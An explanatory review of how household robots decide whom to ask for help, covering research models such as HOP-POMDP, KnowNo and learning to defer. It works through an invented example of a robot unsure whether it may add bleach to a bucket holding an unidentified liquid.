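# Who answers a household robot's request for help

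## What a household robot asks, and whom it expects to answer

A household robot does chores such as mopping, tidying and folding laundry. When it cannot safely judge a situation, it can stop and send a person a request for help, which may be a question or a call for action. For example, a robot mopping a kitchen floor may pick up a bottle of bleach to add to the bucket, then find that the bucket already holds a liquid it cannot identify. Adding bleach to plain water is routine, but bleach gives off chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic descaler and toxic chloramine vapour when mixed with a cleaner containing ammonia. The robot therefore asks whether it may pour the bleach.

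A helper is anyone the robot may ask for help. An adult resident may be in the next room and able to come and look. Another may be at work and reachable by phone, with only the robot's message and perhaps a photograph to judge from. A child may be the only person in the house. A visitor, such as a plumber, can see a full bucket but probably does not know who filled it. Companies such as 1X and Tau Robotics also supply remote operators, who see through the robot's cameras and guide or control it from elsewhere.

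### From trigger to action

A request for help passes through six steps.

1. Trigger. The robot detects that it cannot safely go on. Here the trigger is a liquid that the robot did not put in the bucket and cannot name.
2. Choice of helper. The robot's software picks someone to ask, either by a fixed rule or by an estimate of who is likely to know.
3. Delivery. The request goes out as speech in the room, a message on a phone or an alert on an operator's screen. A photograph of the bucket, if the robot attaches one, shows colour and foam but carries no smell.
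4. Wait. The robot holds off for a set time. A helper's availability is the probability that the helper gives any answer before the robot stops waiting.
5. Answer. A helper's accuracy is the probability that an answer is right, given that one comes.
6. Action. The robot pours, or it leaves the bleach alone. If the answer is doubtful or missing, the robot can pass the request to the next helper on a list, which is escalation. When no usable answer comes at all, it needs a fallback action, such as capping the bottle and putting it back on a high shelf.

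Every request also interrupts the helper or the household, or takes their time or money, so a robot can't ask everybody about everything. If it asks too often, people learn to ignore it and are less likely to answer when a question is important.

### Information, permission and physical help

A helper can give the robot a fact it lacks ("I filled that bucket from the tap ten minutes ago"), permission to act ("go ahead"), or physical help. A resident can help physically on the spot, for example by emptying the bucket into the drain. An operator elsewhere can help through teleoperation, the direct control of a robot's movements from a distance, for example by steering the arm to set a bottle down.

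One person often cannot give all three. The plumber in the kitchen can read out the label on an empty container beside the bucket, but the decision about what goes on the floor belongs to the owner, who is at the office and cannot see into the bucket.

When a robot asks "May I pour?", it is requesting permission, but the danger comes from not knowing what is in the bucket. A resident who believes it holds water may say yes, and the robot still won't know what the liquid is. A more careful robot would first say, "There is a liquid in the bucket that I can't identify. What is it?" The resident can then answer "I don't know", while a yes-or-no question about pouring tends to hide that the resident doesn't know.

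*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, software that lets a general-purpose AI model run a robot. On each turn, the model reads a summary of what the robot has seen, picks one tool, such as driving somewhere or grasping an object, and gets back a result. Two of the tools communicate with a person. The first, query_user, asks a question and waits for the answer. Wang and colleagues give it three uses: asking the person to choose among objects that look alike, to confirm a borderline action, or to give permission before the robot touches something personal. The second, notify_user, tells the person something without waiting for a reply, for instance that a long action is starting or that the robot can't do the task.

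Only query_user holds back the pour into the bucket. If the robot instead calls notify_user with "adding bleach now", it protects nobody, because it pours the bleach whether or not anyone hears.

Wang and colleagues treat a question as a last resort, after the model has checked its stored map of the scene and its current camera views. The question can include pictures of the candidate objects, so that the answer identifies a particular object and later steps of the task can use it. Thea's memory also keeps settled answers as standing preferences, to avoid repeating questions. That works well for "the blue mug is mine", but it would be dangerous for "yes, you may pour", which applied to one bucket on one day. When the model selects what to keep at the end of each task, it would have to distinguish lasting preferences from one-time permissions.

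Thea's pair of tools comes from coding agents, which are AI programs that write software. Wang and colleagues note that these agents keep the user reachable throughout a task. A programmer waiting for code is usually at the keyboard, but someone who sets a robot to mop the kitchen may well do so in order to leave.

### How much home robots do alone

How much help a robot needs depends on how much it can do alone. In September 2026, the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes that the robots had never entered. The chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the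 count as 237 successes in 420 trials, scored blind.

The scoring was strict. According to a second Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys, partial success earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure had already trained the three behaviours in other places, so only the homes and objects were new to the robots. Figure also ran the test itself, and its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), wrote that "we rented 30 homes in the Bay Area".

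The robot finished more than half of its chores in unfamiliar houses, which is much better than the 9% version, but in 183 of 420 trials the chore did not get done without help. The test counted safety interventions as failures, so it does not show how many of those trials could have succeeded with a helper. Toys, towels and bedding also do not pose the kind of hazard that the bucket does.

That last difference matters because robots can also respond to failure by trying again. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this helps. If each step of a chore succeeds with probability 0.85, a ten-step chore succeeds only about 20% of the time (0.85 multiplied by itself ten times). If the robot checks each step with an evaluator that is right nine times in ten, and can attempt each step up to five times, their formula gives a success rate of about 98% per step and about 82% for the whole chore. The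 calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before, which is reasonable for a dropped towel. But bleach poured into a bucket can't be taken back out, so the robot has to check an irreversible step before acting, and asking a person is one way to do that.

Researchers planning for more capable robots still expect them to ask people for help. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed purpose-trained robot controllers on many benchmarks without task-specific training, but still counts reliable performance in new scenes as a central challenge. Its six-step loop runs from interpreting what the user wants to verifying the result, and the robot may ask the user whenever the intent or the evidence is insufficient. The roadmap also describes four levels of delegated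 work, using a home breakfast as the example: a single movement, a complete task, a coordinated series of tasks, and a standing role that the robot fills day after day. People delegate a standing role so that they don't have to be there. As robots move up these levels, they may ask for help less often, but the person they would ask is also less likely to be in the room.

### The helper who is always there and always right

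Much of the research on robots that ask for help began by assuming a more convenient helper. A standard tool in this work is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. The robot cannot observe the true state directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state ("water, 70%; descaler, 30%"), updates these as evidence comes in, and chooses actions that do well on average given those probabilities.

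*Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) introduced a special case in which the robot observes nothing unless it consults an oracle, which may be a human or a highly accurate sensor. The robot can consult the oracle in any state and learn exactly what that state is, for a fixed penalty. In the kitchen this would mean that someone is always on hand, always knows what is in the bucket, and can be asked for the same small penalty each time. The robot should then ask whenever the penalty is smaller than the expected loss from acting without knowing the state.

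Under this assumption, asking and acting can be treated separately. This let Armstrong-Crews and Veloso assign a value to a piece of information, and their algorithm solved a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of state and action. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes a model from other researchers in which the robot asks for a fact about a particular object instead of the full state of the world, a request closer to what a resident could answer.

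*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, one of the best-known systems of the language-model era. KnowNo decides when a robot that plans with a language model should ask a human for help, and it assumes that someone is conveniently available to answer. In the paper's example, a person tells the robot to place the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

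KnowNo has the language model propose four possible next steps, adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model give each option a confidence score. The raw scores are unreliable, so Ren and colleagues first calibrate them with a technique called conformal prediction. Using about 400 example situations in which they know the right option, they set a threshold low enough that the right option's score clears it in a chosen share of cases, say 85%. In use, the robot keeps every option above the threshold. If only one remains, it acts, and if several remain, it shows them to a person. In the bucket example, suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives 0.55 to "pour the bleach" and 0.35 to "put the bleach away". Both scores clear the threshold, so the robot asks.

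The method is appealing because it guarantees a success rate. If the robot keeps the right option on its list at least 85% of the time, and the person always picks it out, the robot completes at least 85% of its tasks (strictly, with high probability over the choice of calibration examples). In office kitchen trials that included the two bowls, the robot settled on a correct plan 87% of the time with help and 62% without. It finished the task in 76% and 51% of trials, respectively, because the arm can fail to carry out a correct plan. It asked for help in 67% of trials, which would be tiresome in a home, though Ren and colleagues had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose.

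The proof assumes "accurate human help", meaning that the person chooses the right option if the robot offers it and halts the robot otherwise. In a separate experiment on sorting food, Ren and colleagues simulated a person with a fixed preference for eggs and fruit over doughnuts. They list the need for faithful help as one of the method's limitations and say their setup does not consider human error.

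Suppose the helper picks a wrong option in one request out of ten, and the robot asks for help in 67% of cases, as it did in the kitchen. Up to 6.7 percentage points of successes then become failures, and the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%. The change in the kind of failure is worse than the lower success rate. When a perfect helper finds no right option on the list, the robot halts and the floor stays dirty, but when a fallible helper picks a wrong option, the robot carries it out.

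The assumption is still fair for many of KnowNo's questions. The person who said "the bowl" knows better than anyone which bowl they meant. But the contents of the bucket don't depend on what anyone intended. Ren and colleagues also leave out the case in which a person tells the robot something about what it is looking at, which is the help the mopping robot needs.

The objection to assuming an ideal helper is older than KnowNo. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, observed that many robots relied on supervisors who were always available and accurate, and that nobody could employ such a supervisor for every robot. They proposed asking the people already in the building instead. Because those people may be busy, away from their desks or wrong, they modelled each person's availability, accuracy and how disruptive it would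 be to ask them separately. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the operator's expertise, and whether help would be useful, as unknowns that the robot has to take into account.

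## Choosing whom to ask

A robot can choose a helper without estimating anything. *Help, Anyone?* (Bajones, Weiss and Vincze, 2016) describes a planned robot that first asks whoever gave it its last command, because such people were more willing to help, and otherwise asks the nearest person. In the kitchen this works well if the adult who ordered the mopping also filled the bucket and is still at home. If that adult has gone to work, the nearest person may be a six-year-old. The rule accounts for willingness and distance but not for whether the person knows the answer.

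### People as a source of observations

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey's model, a POMDP, weighs these things against each other. A POMDP has states that the world may be in (the bucket holds water, or it holds descaler), actions (pour, stop, ask) and observations (foam in the camera image, a spoken answer). Its transition function gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, its observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state, and its reward function gives the gain or loss from each action. The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states. After an observation, the robot updates its belief by multiplying each state's probability by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Solving the POMDP means finding a rule, called a policy, that assigns an action to every belief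 and has the highest expected total reward.

Rosenthal and colleagues treat a person's answer as one more observation, and call their model a Human Observation Provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP. Their robot drives through an office building and sometimes loses track of where it is. People sit in known offices, and the robot can ask only the person at its current location. That person can tell the robot where it is, but does not direct it.

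Let s stand for a place, and so also for the person who sits there. The model describes each person with three quantities:

- Availability: αₛ = Σ p(o | s, ask), summed over every answer o except "no answer". The probability of no answer is 1 − αₛ.
- Accuracy: ηₛ = p(oₛ | s, ask) / αₛ, where oₛ is the correct answer, "you are at s".
- Cost of asking: λₛ. The reward is −λₛ if the person answers and 0 if the person doesn't.

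If a colleague answers 40% of requests and correctly answers 30% of all requests, their availability is 0.4 and their accuracy is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

A robot can average two readings from a noisy sensor, but it won't get a different observation by asking the same person again. So when the person doesn't answer, the robot's policy is to take its fallback action, which is the best action that doesn't involve asking.

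Rosenthal and colleagues tried the model on a map of their own building, with 37 offices and data on how often the occupants were available. The policy sent the robot to its laboratory by a longer route because more people along it were likely to answer. A household robot could apply the same idea to timing by mopping while the adults are home.

### Learning who answers

A new robot does not know anyone's availability or accuracy. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates both while the robot works. Sometimes the robot follows its current best policy, and sometimes it takes a random action to gather information. When it has asked someone, it updates its availability estimates as follows, where t is the number of the current run and b(s) is the robot's belief that it is at s:

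- after no answer: αₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) αₛ
- after any answer: αₛ ← (1 − b(s)/t) αₛ + b(s)/t

The weight b(s) is needed because the robot may be unsure whose office it is at. Suppose that on its tenth run it assigns probability 0.75 to being at Ann's door and 0.25 to being at Ben's. If it asks for help and nobody answers, its estimate for Ann falls from 0.70 to about 0.65 and its estimate for Ben from 0.40 to 0.39, although only one of them failed to answer. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may therefore never reach the true values. If one person is always in and another never is, the robot will still attribute some of the second person's failures to answer to the first.

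LM-HOP updates its accuracy estimates in the same way. When a person names a place, the estimate for that place rises in proportion to the robot's belief that it is there, and the estimate for each other place falls in proportion to the robot's belief that it is in that place. To save computation, the robot works out a new policy only when a statistical test shows, with 95% confidence, that people's behaviour differs from the current estimates.

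In a small simulated test, the robot chose between two moves, each meant to take it to a different person. A move reached the intended person 75% of the time and the other person the rest of the time. The robot then had to choose a second move, and the right choice depended on which person it had reached. The right move earned 10 and the wrong one −10, so asking "where am I?" was useful. Each answer reduced the reward by 1. The two people were available to answer 70% and 40% of the time, and their answers were always correct. The robot's estimates of these rates started at zero and were 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. By then it had recalculated its policy 20 to 30 times, whereas earlier methods needed between a thousand and a million recalculations on a problem of similar size.

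The learning was expensive, though. Over 10,000 runs LM-HOP earned 3.0 per run on average, compared with 5.6 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. A robot that never asked anyone, and simply assumed that its first move had worked, would be right 75% of the time and earn about 5. A version of the algorithm that never explored earned 4.7. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP, because the other version did very badly whenever it happened to try the less available person first. (Their printed pseudocode makes random actions more common as the runs go on. That is the reverse of normal practice and hard to square with these rewards, so it is probably a slip.)

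### The bucket in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot assigns a probability of 0.2 that the liquid in the bucket is dangerous to mix with bleach. Pouring bleach into a dangerous liquid carries a penalty of 100. Stopping when the liquid is harmless carries a penalty of 5, because the floor isn't cleaned with bleach. A correct decision carries no penalty.

If the robot asks nobody, pouring has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and stopping has an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it stops. Asking a helper is worthwhile only if it brings the expected loss below 4.

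Take an adult with availability 0.5, accuracy 0.95 and a cost of asking of 1. When the adult answers, there are four possible cases:

- The liquid is harmless and the adult says "safe": 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.
- The liquid is dangerous and the adult says "safe": 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.
- The liquid is harmless and the adult says "dangerous": 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
- The liquid is dangerous and the adult says "dangerous": 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19.

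If the adult answers "safe", the probability of danger is 0.01 / 0.77, or 1.3%, and the robot pours. If the adult answers "dangerous", it is 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%, and the robot stops. The remaining mistakes give an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 5 = 1.2, and asking adds 1, for a total of 2.2. Half the time the adult doesn't answer, and the robot stops, with an expected loss of 4. The expected loss from asking is therefore 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.1. This is less than the 4 from stopping without asking, so the robot should ask.

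A child with availability 0.95 and accuracy 0.7 is nearly always there to answer. The child says "safe" about a harmless liquid with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and about a dangerous one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. After hearing "safe", the robot still stops, because pouring would add 0.06 × 100 = 6 to its expected loss and stopping adds only 0.56 × 5 = 2.8. It also stops after "dangerous". Since the robot stops either way, the child's answer has no value, and any penalty for asking brings no benefit.

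To find out how accurate a helper must be for "safe" to justify pouring, compare the two costs for a general accuracy η:

0.2 × (1 − η) × 100 < 0.8 × η × 5

This simplifies to 20(1 − η) < 4η, so η must exceed 20/24, or about 0.83. If p is the probability of danger, L the loss from pouring wrongly and c the loss from stopping needlessly, the threshold is pL / (pL + (1 − p)c). The threshold rises quickly with the severity of the hazard. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, the helper would need an accuracy of 0.98.

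A remote operator with availability 0.9 and accuracy 0.85 just clears the original threshold. When the operator answers "safe", pouring contributes 0.03 × 100 = 3 to the expected loss and stopping contributes 0.68 × 5 = 3.4, so the robot pours. False warnings add 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, for a total of 3.6. Leaving the bleach alone without asking has an expected loss of 4, so the operator's answer saves 0.4, but asking adds 2. Including the chance that the operator is unavailable, the expected loss from asking is 0.9 × (3.6 + 2) + 0.1 × 4 = 5.44, which is worse than leaving the bleach alone.

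| Helper | Availability | Accuracy | Cost of asking | Saving per answer, before that cost | Expected cost if asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Child | 0.95 | 0.7 | any | 0 | 4 or more |
| Remote operator | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.4 | 5.44 |

Above the threshold, an answer saves 24η − 20. The expected gain from asking is this saving minus the cost of asking, multiplied by availability. The operator would be worth asking if the cost of asking were below 0.4, or if it stayed at 2 and the operator's accuracy were above about 0.92. Availability changes the size of the gain but never its sign, so the robot should prefer the adult who answers half the time to the child who nearly always does. If the adult doesn't answer, the robot can ask someone else. With a second adult of the same accuracy, availability and cost next on the list,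 the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 3.1 = 2.65.

### Unanswered requests and busy people

The robot can ignore availability in this decision only because HOP-POMDP assigns no cost to unanswered requests. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a person who didn't answer was not bothered, and they note that the robot can therefore take more risks in whom it tries. That assumption may hold for an empty office, but at home an unanswered request can still bother someone. The adult's phone may buzz in a meeting, or a resident may hear the robot call and decide to ignore it. If every request has a cost of 1, answered or not, the expected cost of asking the adult rises from 3.1 to 3.6, and asking is worthwhile only if the adult answers more than about 36% of requests.

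Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, do charge for every request, including those that people refuse. They also split availability into a lasting trait of the person and that person's current situation. In their model the probability of help is 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), with

f = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ

Here h is the person's general helpfulness, which the robot has to infer, b is how busy the person is, and ρ is how often the robot has recently asked. With values fitted to data from a virtual office, an average person with free time has a probability of about 0.49 of helping. The probability falls to 0.20 if that person has barely enough time to help and still finish a task, and the robot has asked in two of their last five encounters.

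In another online test, with 100 people, a robot using this model earned about 1.5 times the reward of a robot that treated availability as a fixed trait, much as HOP-POMDP does. Its users turned down or ignored an average of 3.9 requests, compared with 6.9 for the other robot. But a robot that learns who is helpful will keep asking that person. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could put more of the burden on women, and suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly. Without the penalty, a parent who always answers would get nearly all of the requests in a family.

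Asking also takes the robot's time. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied software agents that share one busy person, and assigned separate penalties to notifying the person, to the answer, and to each period a task remains unfinished. An agent with other work to do can gain by asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. It can also keep searching for the information itself and withdraw the question if it succeeds. A mopping robot could send its question, vacuum the hall while it waits, and withdraw the request if it finds the empty container with a readable label.

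Few of these models account for human error. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built a household robot that estimates from the conversation so far how likely a person is to agree to help. It divides the person's expected effort by that probability, so someone half as likely to agree counts as requiring twice the effort. But they assume that anyone who agrees will carry out the step perfectly, which is reasonable for closing a box but much less so for identifying a liquid.

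### Why one number for accuracy is not enough

HOP-POMDP models people as fallible, but gives each person a single accuracy. This is enough in the office, where each person sits in one place and has only one correct answer. In the kitchen, the adult may face either a harmless or a dangerous liquid and can be better at recognising one than the other, which a single accuracy can't represent.

Suppose two adults are each right 95% of the time overall. The first errs only by calling harmless liquids dangerous, so asking this adult reduces the expected loss from 4 to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The second errs only by calling dangerous liquids safe. When the second adult says "safe", the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for pouring and 0.8 × 5 = 4 for stopping, so the robot stops whatever the answer, and asking doesn't help. Someone who called every liquid safe would be right 80% of the time in this example.

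The way LM-HOP learns accuracy makes this worse, because it credits answers according to the robot's own belief, with no outside check on whether they were right. If the robot scored an adult this way in the kitchen, the answer "safe" would earn a credit of 0.8 and "dangerous" only 0.2, since the robot already believed danger was unlikely. An adult who was always right would say "safe" 80% of the time and "dangerous" 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An adult who always said "it's fine" would score 0.8. The robot would rank the careless helper above the perfect one, and it would stop asking the perfect one because 0.68 is below the threshold of 0.83.

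A household robot that phones for help has a record of whom it called, so it will rarely attribute an unanswered call to the wrong person. It can learn each person's availability by counting how often they answer.

### Why rare hazards teach so little

Checking answers against the facts would remove the bias, but the facts are often missing. When a helper says "dangerous" and the robot doesn't add bleach to a bucket, somebody later empties the bucket and the robot never learns what was in it. When a helper wrongly says "safe", the robot adds the bleach and discovers the mistake when the mixture gives off gas.

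The robot would also see too few cases to judge how reliable a helper is. Even if it meets an unidentified bucket every week, one in five is dangerous, and the adult answers half the requests, it gets only about five answers a year about dangerous buckets. A helper who recognises 95% of hazards has a 77% chance of getting all five right, and one who recognises only 80% still has a 33% chance. To show with 95% confidence that a helper misses fewer than one hazard in twenty, the robot would need the helper to recognise 59 dangerous buckets in a row, which would take more than eleven years. LM-HOP needed 1,000 to 2,000 runs to approach the true values in its small test.

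The robot can't rely on random exploration either, because one of the actions it could randomly choose in this kitchen is to pour. A manufacturer could pool answers from many homes to estimate how well adults in general recognise descaler. That estimate would be a useful starting value, but it would not show whether the adult in this home knows what is under the sink.

### Helpers who are good at different questions

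Researchers working on classifier training studied unreliable helpers before Rosenthal and colleagues did. In active learning, a program picks the examples it would learn most from and asks an "oracle" to label them. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) criticized active learning for assuming a single oracle that is always right, always answers, and charges either nothing or the same amount for every label. Their method drops all four assumptions and jointly chooses which example to ask about and which oracle to ask, within a fixed budget.

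*A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2016) restates the problem using a probability of response, a probability of a correct answer and a cost, each of which depends on the oracle and the question. This suits a household, where one adult may know what is in the cleaning cupboard and another may know which medicines are in use. To estimate the probabilities, the program first asks about a few typical examples and assumes that an oracle who didn't answer one of them probably won't answer similar ones.

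Donmez and Carbonell had separate rules for reluctant and for fallible oracles. The rule for reluctant oracles multiplies the value of a label by the probability of a response and divides by the cost so far. The rule for fallible oracles uses the probability of a correct answer instead. Wray and Zilberstein show how these rules fail when an oracle is both reluctant and fallible. In one of their tests, the first oracle always answers, is always right and costs 1. The second answers half the time but is right only 1% of the time, and the third answers 1% of the time and is right half the time. The second and third each cost 0.01. Because of this low cost, the rule for reluctant oracles picks the second, which is nearly always wrong, and the rule for fallible oracles picks the third, which almost never answers. If the robot multiplies both probabilities together before dividing by the cost,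 the first oracle scores 1 and the other two score 0.5. Wray and Zilberstein's method, which also plans ahead over the series of questions, picked the first oracle.

In learning to defer, a more recent line of work, a program either makes a prediction itself or hands the case to one of several experts. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the condition for asking an expert, which is that doing so must reduce the expected loss by more than the expert's fee. Under this rule, the adult was worth asking but the remote operator was not. In the standard form, however, the program adopts the expert's answer unchanged. If the robot deferred to the child in this way, it would pour whenever the child said "safe", at an expected loss of 0.06 × 100 + 0.24 × 5 = 7.2. If it instead treats the child's answer as evidence and stops anyway, the loss stays at 4.

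The best helper to ask can also depend on what the robot shows them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that chooses an expert together with an extra piece of information for that expert, so a weaker expert can become the best choice once informed. Suppose a close-up of the empty container beside the bucket raised the remote operator's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.95. The answer would then save 2.8 for a price of 2, and the expected cost of asking the operator would fall from 5.44 to about 3.3, close to the expected cost of asking the adult.

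Standard training needs every expert's answer to every labelled example, so a household with four helpers and 400 photographs of buckets would have to answer 1,600 questions before the robot started work. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to reduce that number by asking only some of the experts about each example.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, study conditions closer to those in a home. Their program learns while choosing from a changing group of experts whose reliability may drift, and it gets feedback only on the expert it asked. They prove that its average disadvantage compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the general case, the guaranteed bound on this disadvantage shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The program also has to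 know who is available before it chooses and find out afterwards whether the answer was correct, but a robot waiting for a reply from someone's phone has neither piece of information.

### Learning from whether help worked

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* measures what happened after the help arrived, rather than judging answers as true or false. Its robot explores unfamiliar terrain while a remote operator supervises and can place a waypoint on the map to guide it past an obstacle. Jiang, Paris and colleagues used 134 simulated exploration runs to train the policy that decides when the robot alerts the operator. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much after an intervention. An alert that led to progress earned a reward of 6 to 11, while a step of unaided progress earned 1.

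Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy in simulation with a fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. With simulated novice operators, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy and 190 under the fixed rule, and it recovered from trouble in 41 seconds instead of 101. With simulated experts, it explored 232 square metres instead of 199. They also replayed 40 situations with and without the operator's help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with it. Without this second comparison, the operator might get credit for recoveries the robot would have made alone.

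Twenty people then each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while checking the labels on objects it had detected.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

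These differences were statistically significant, but the small improvement in recovery time was not. People did not trust the robot more or find the learned alerts more useful. Most participants were novices, so the results are weaker evidence about the trained operators a company would employ.

There is one operator, so the policy only has to choose whether to ask. To choose among several people, a robot would need to predict how helpful each one would be, and have enough experience with each to learn this. An alert also counts as justified and earns a reward of 1 if nobody responds and the robot stays stuck, so a robot trained this way at home could keep calling someone who never answers.

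The method does suit everyday failures, such as a robot getting wedged behind the sofa or failing to find the second sleeve of a shirt. The robot can see within seconds whether the help worked, and a bad suggestion does little harm, so the robot can learn from its helpers' mistakes.

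## When people are out or busy

A robot can learn only from helpers who answer, and many requests go unanswered. The adults may be at work, or they may be at home but on a call. The robot hears nothing in either case, but it should respond differently. Someone on a call in the next room will probably be free soon, so it makes sense to ask again later, whereas repeating the request in an empty house achieves nothing.

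### How often nobody is home

In most American homes, someone is in for at least part of every weekday. *Household demographics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026), a table from the US Energy Information Administration, lists 132.5 million homes, of which 86.9 million (66%) typically have someone in on all five weekdays and 13.9 million (11%) on none. CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026) reports that the survey behind the table had 16,676 respondents and that 36% of homes have a smart speaker, which a robot could use to call out in rooms it can't reach.

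A third of these homes have only one resident, so when that person goes out, the robot has no other resident to ask. Larger households are more likely to have someone home. According to EIA, someone is home every weekday in 60% of one-person homes and in 73% of homes with five or more people.

These figures don't show how many hours a day someone is in. The Energy Technologies Institute, a British research body, worked that out from travel diaries that about 64,500 households kept between 2003 and 2010. At 11:00 on a weekday, about half the homes were empty, 30% had some residents in, and 20% had all of them in. Even on weekday nights, about 13% were empty. Homes with one resident most often stayed empty for nine hours at a time, and homes with four or more residents for six. The times people left and returned shifted by hours from day to day, and returns were harder to predict than departures,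 so a robot can't count on an adult being back at half past five.

People spend more time at home now than when those households kept their diaries. *Homebound* (2024) reports that American adults spent 1 hour 39 minutes more a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. In 2025, 35% of employed Americans did at least some of their work at home on the days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The share was 51% among workers with a bachelor's degree and 19% among those who had only finished high school. Half is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of homes that are empty on a weekday morning today, but it is a reasonable starting point for a robot that knows nothing about its household.

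The robot can improve its initial estimate of whether anyone is home by calling out. Suppose the house is empty with probability 0.5, and that a person who is home answers a call 60% of the time (an invented figure). After one unanswered call, the probability that the house is empty is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71%. After two it is 86%, and after three it is 94%. By then the robot has more to gain from trying a phone. But the calculation assumes the calls are independent, and someone in the shower will miss all three. Even at 94%, the robot shouldn't leave an open bottle of bleach on the floor.

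### Waiting for help or going to fetch it

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University, wheeled robots that carry objects and messages around an office building, had to deal with absent helpers every day. They have no arms, so they need a person to press the elevator buttons. In an early study of the building's occupants, several people were willing to help, but their work schedules limited when they could, and an available person was not always near the robot. Some would leave their offices to move a chair out of its way. However, Nanavati and colleagues cite a figure of 37% for office occupants who noticed a robot seeking help and did not interact with it.

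A robot stuck at an elevator with nobody around can wait for someone to come or drive to an office and bring someone back. *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012) surveyed 50 people to find out which they would prefer. Most said the robot should look for someone at the elevator or coffee machine before disturbing anyone in an office, since a person already there could help with little effort. Most would walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building. Their willingness also depended on whether they were in a meeting, how often the robot had asked that week and how recently it had last asked.

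The planner that Rosenthal and Veloso built on these answers first sends the robot to the place where it needs help. If nobody agrees to help within a time limit, the robot compares the offices and goes to the one with the lowest expected cost. For a given office, that cost is roughly

T + α[A + w(B + uU + (1 − e)F) + (1 − w)R] + (1 − α)R

T is the cost of driving to the office, and α is the probability that someone is in. A is the cost of interrupting that person, who agrees to help with probability w. B is the cost of the walk back to the elevator. With probability u, the helper arrives to find someone else already there, and U is the cost of the resulting annoyance. The helper succeeds with probability e, and F is the cost of failure. R is the cost of trying elsewhere.

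A helper's availability is α × w, where α is the chance that they are home and w is the chance that they agree to help. An adult who is always home but agrees to half of all requests has the same availability as one who is home half the time and always agrees. The robot should still treat them differently, because the first may agree if asked again after lunch, while the second, when out, can't help until they get back.

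The annoyance term U also comes from the survey. After a normal request, 69% of people would let the robot ask again within eight hours, compared with 47% if they had left their desk and found someone already at the elevator. A household robot can cause the same annoyance by calling an adult home from the garden to look at a bucket that someone else has just emptied.

Setting a limit on how long the robot should wait at the elevator was difficult. Rosenthal and Veloso first modelled people as arriving at random at a steady rate, and found that their robot would never leave. In this model, the expected remaining wait stays the same however long the robot has already waited, so if waiting was the better choice at first, it always will be.

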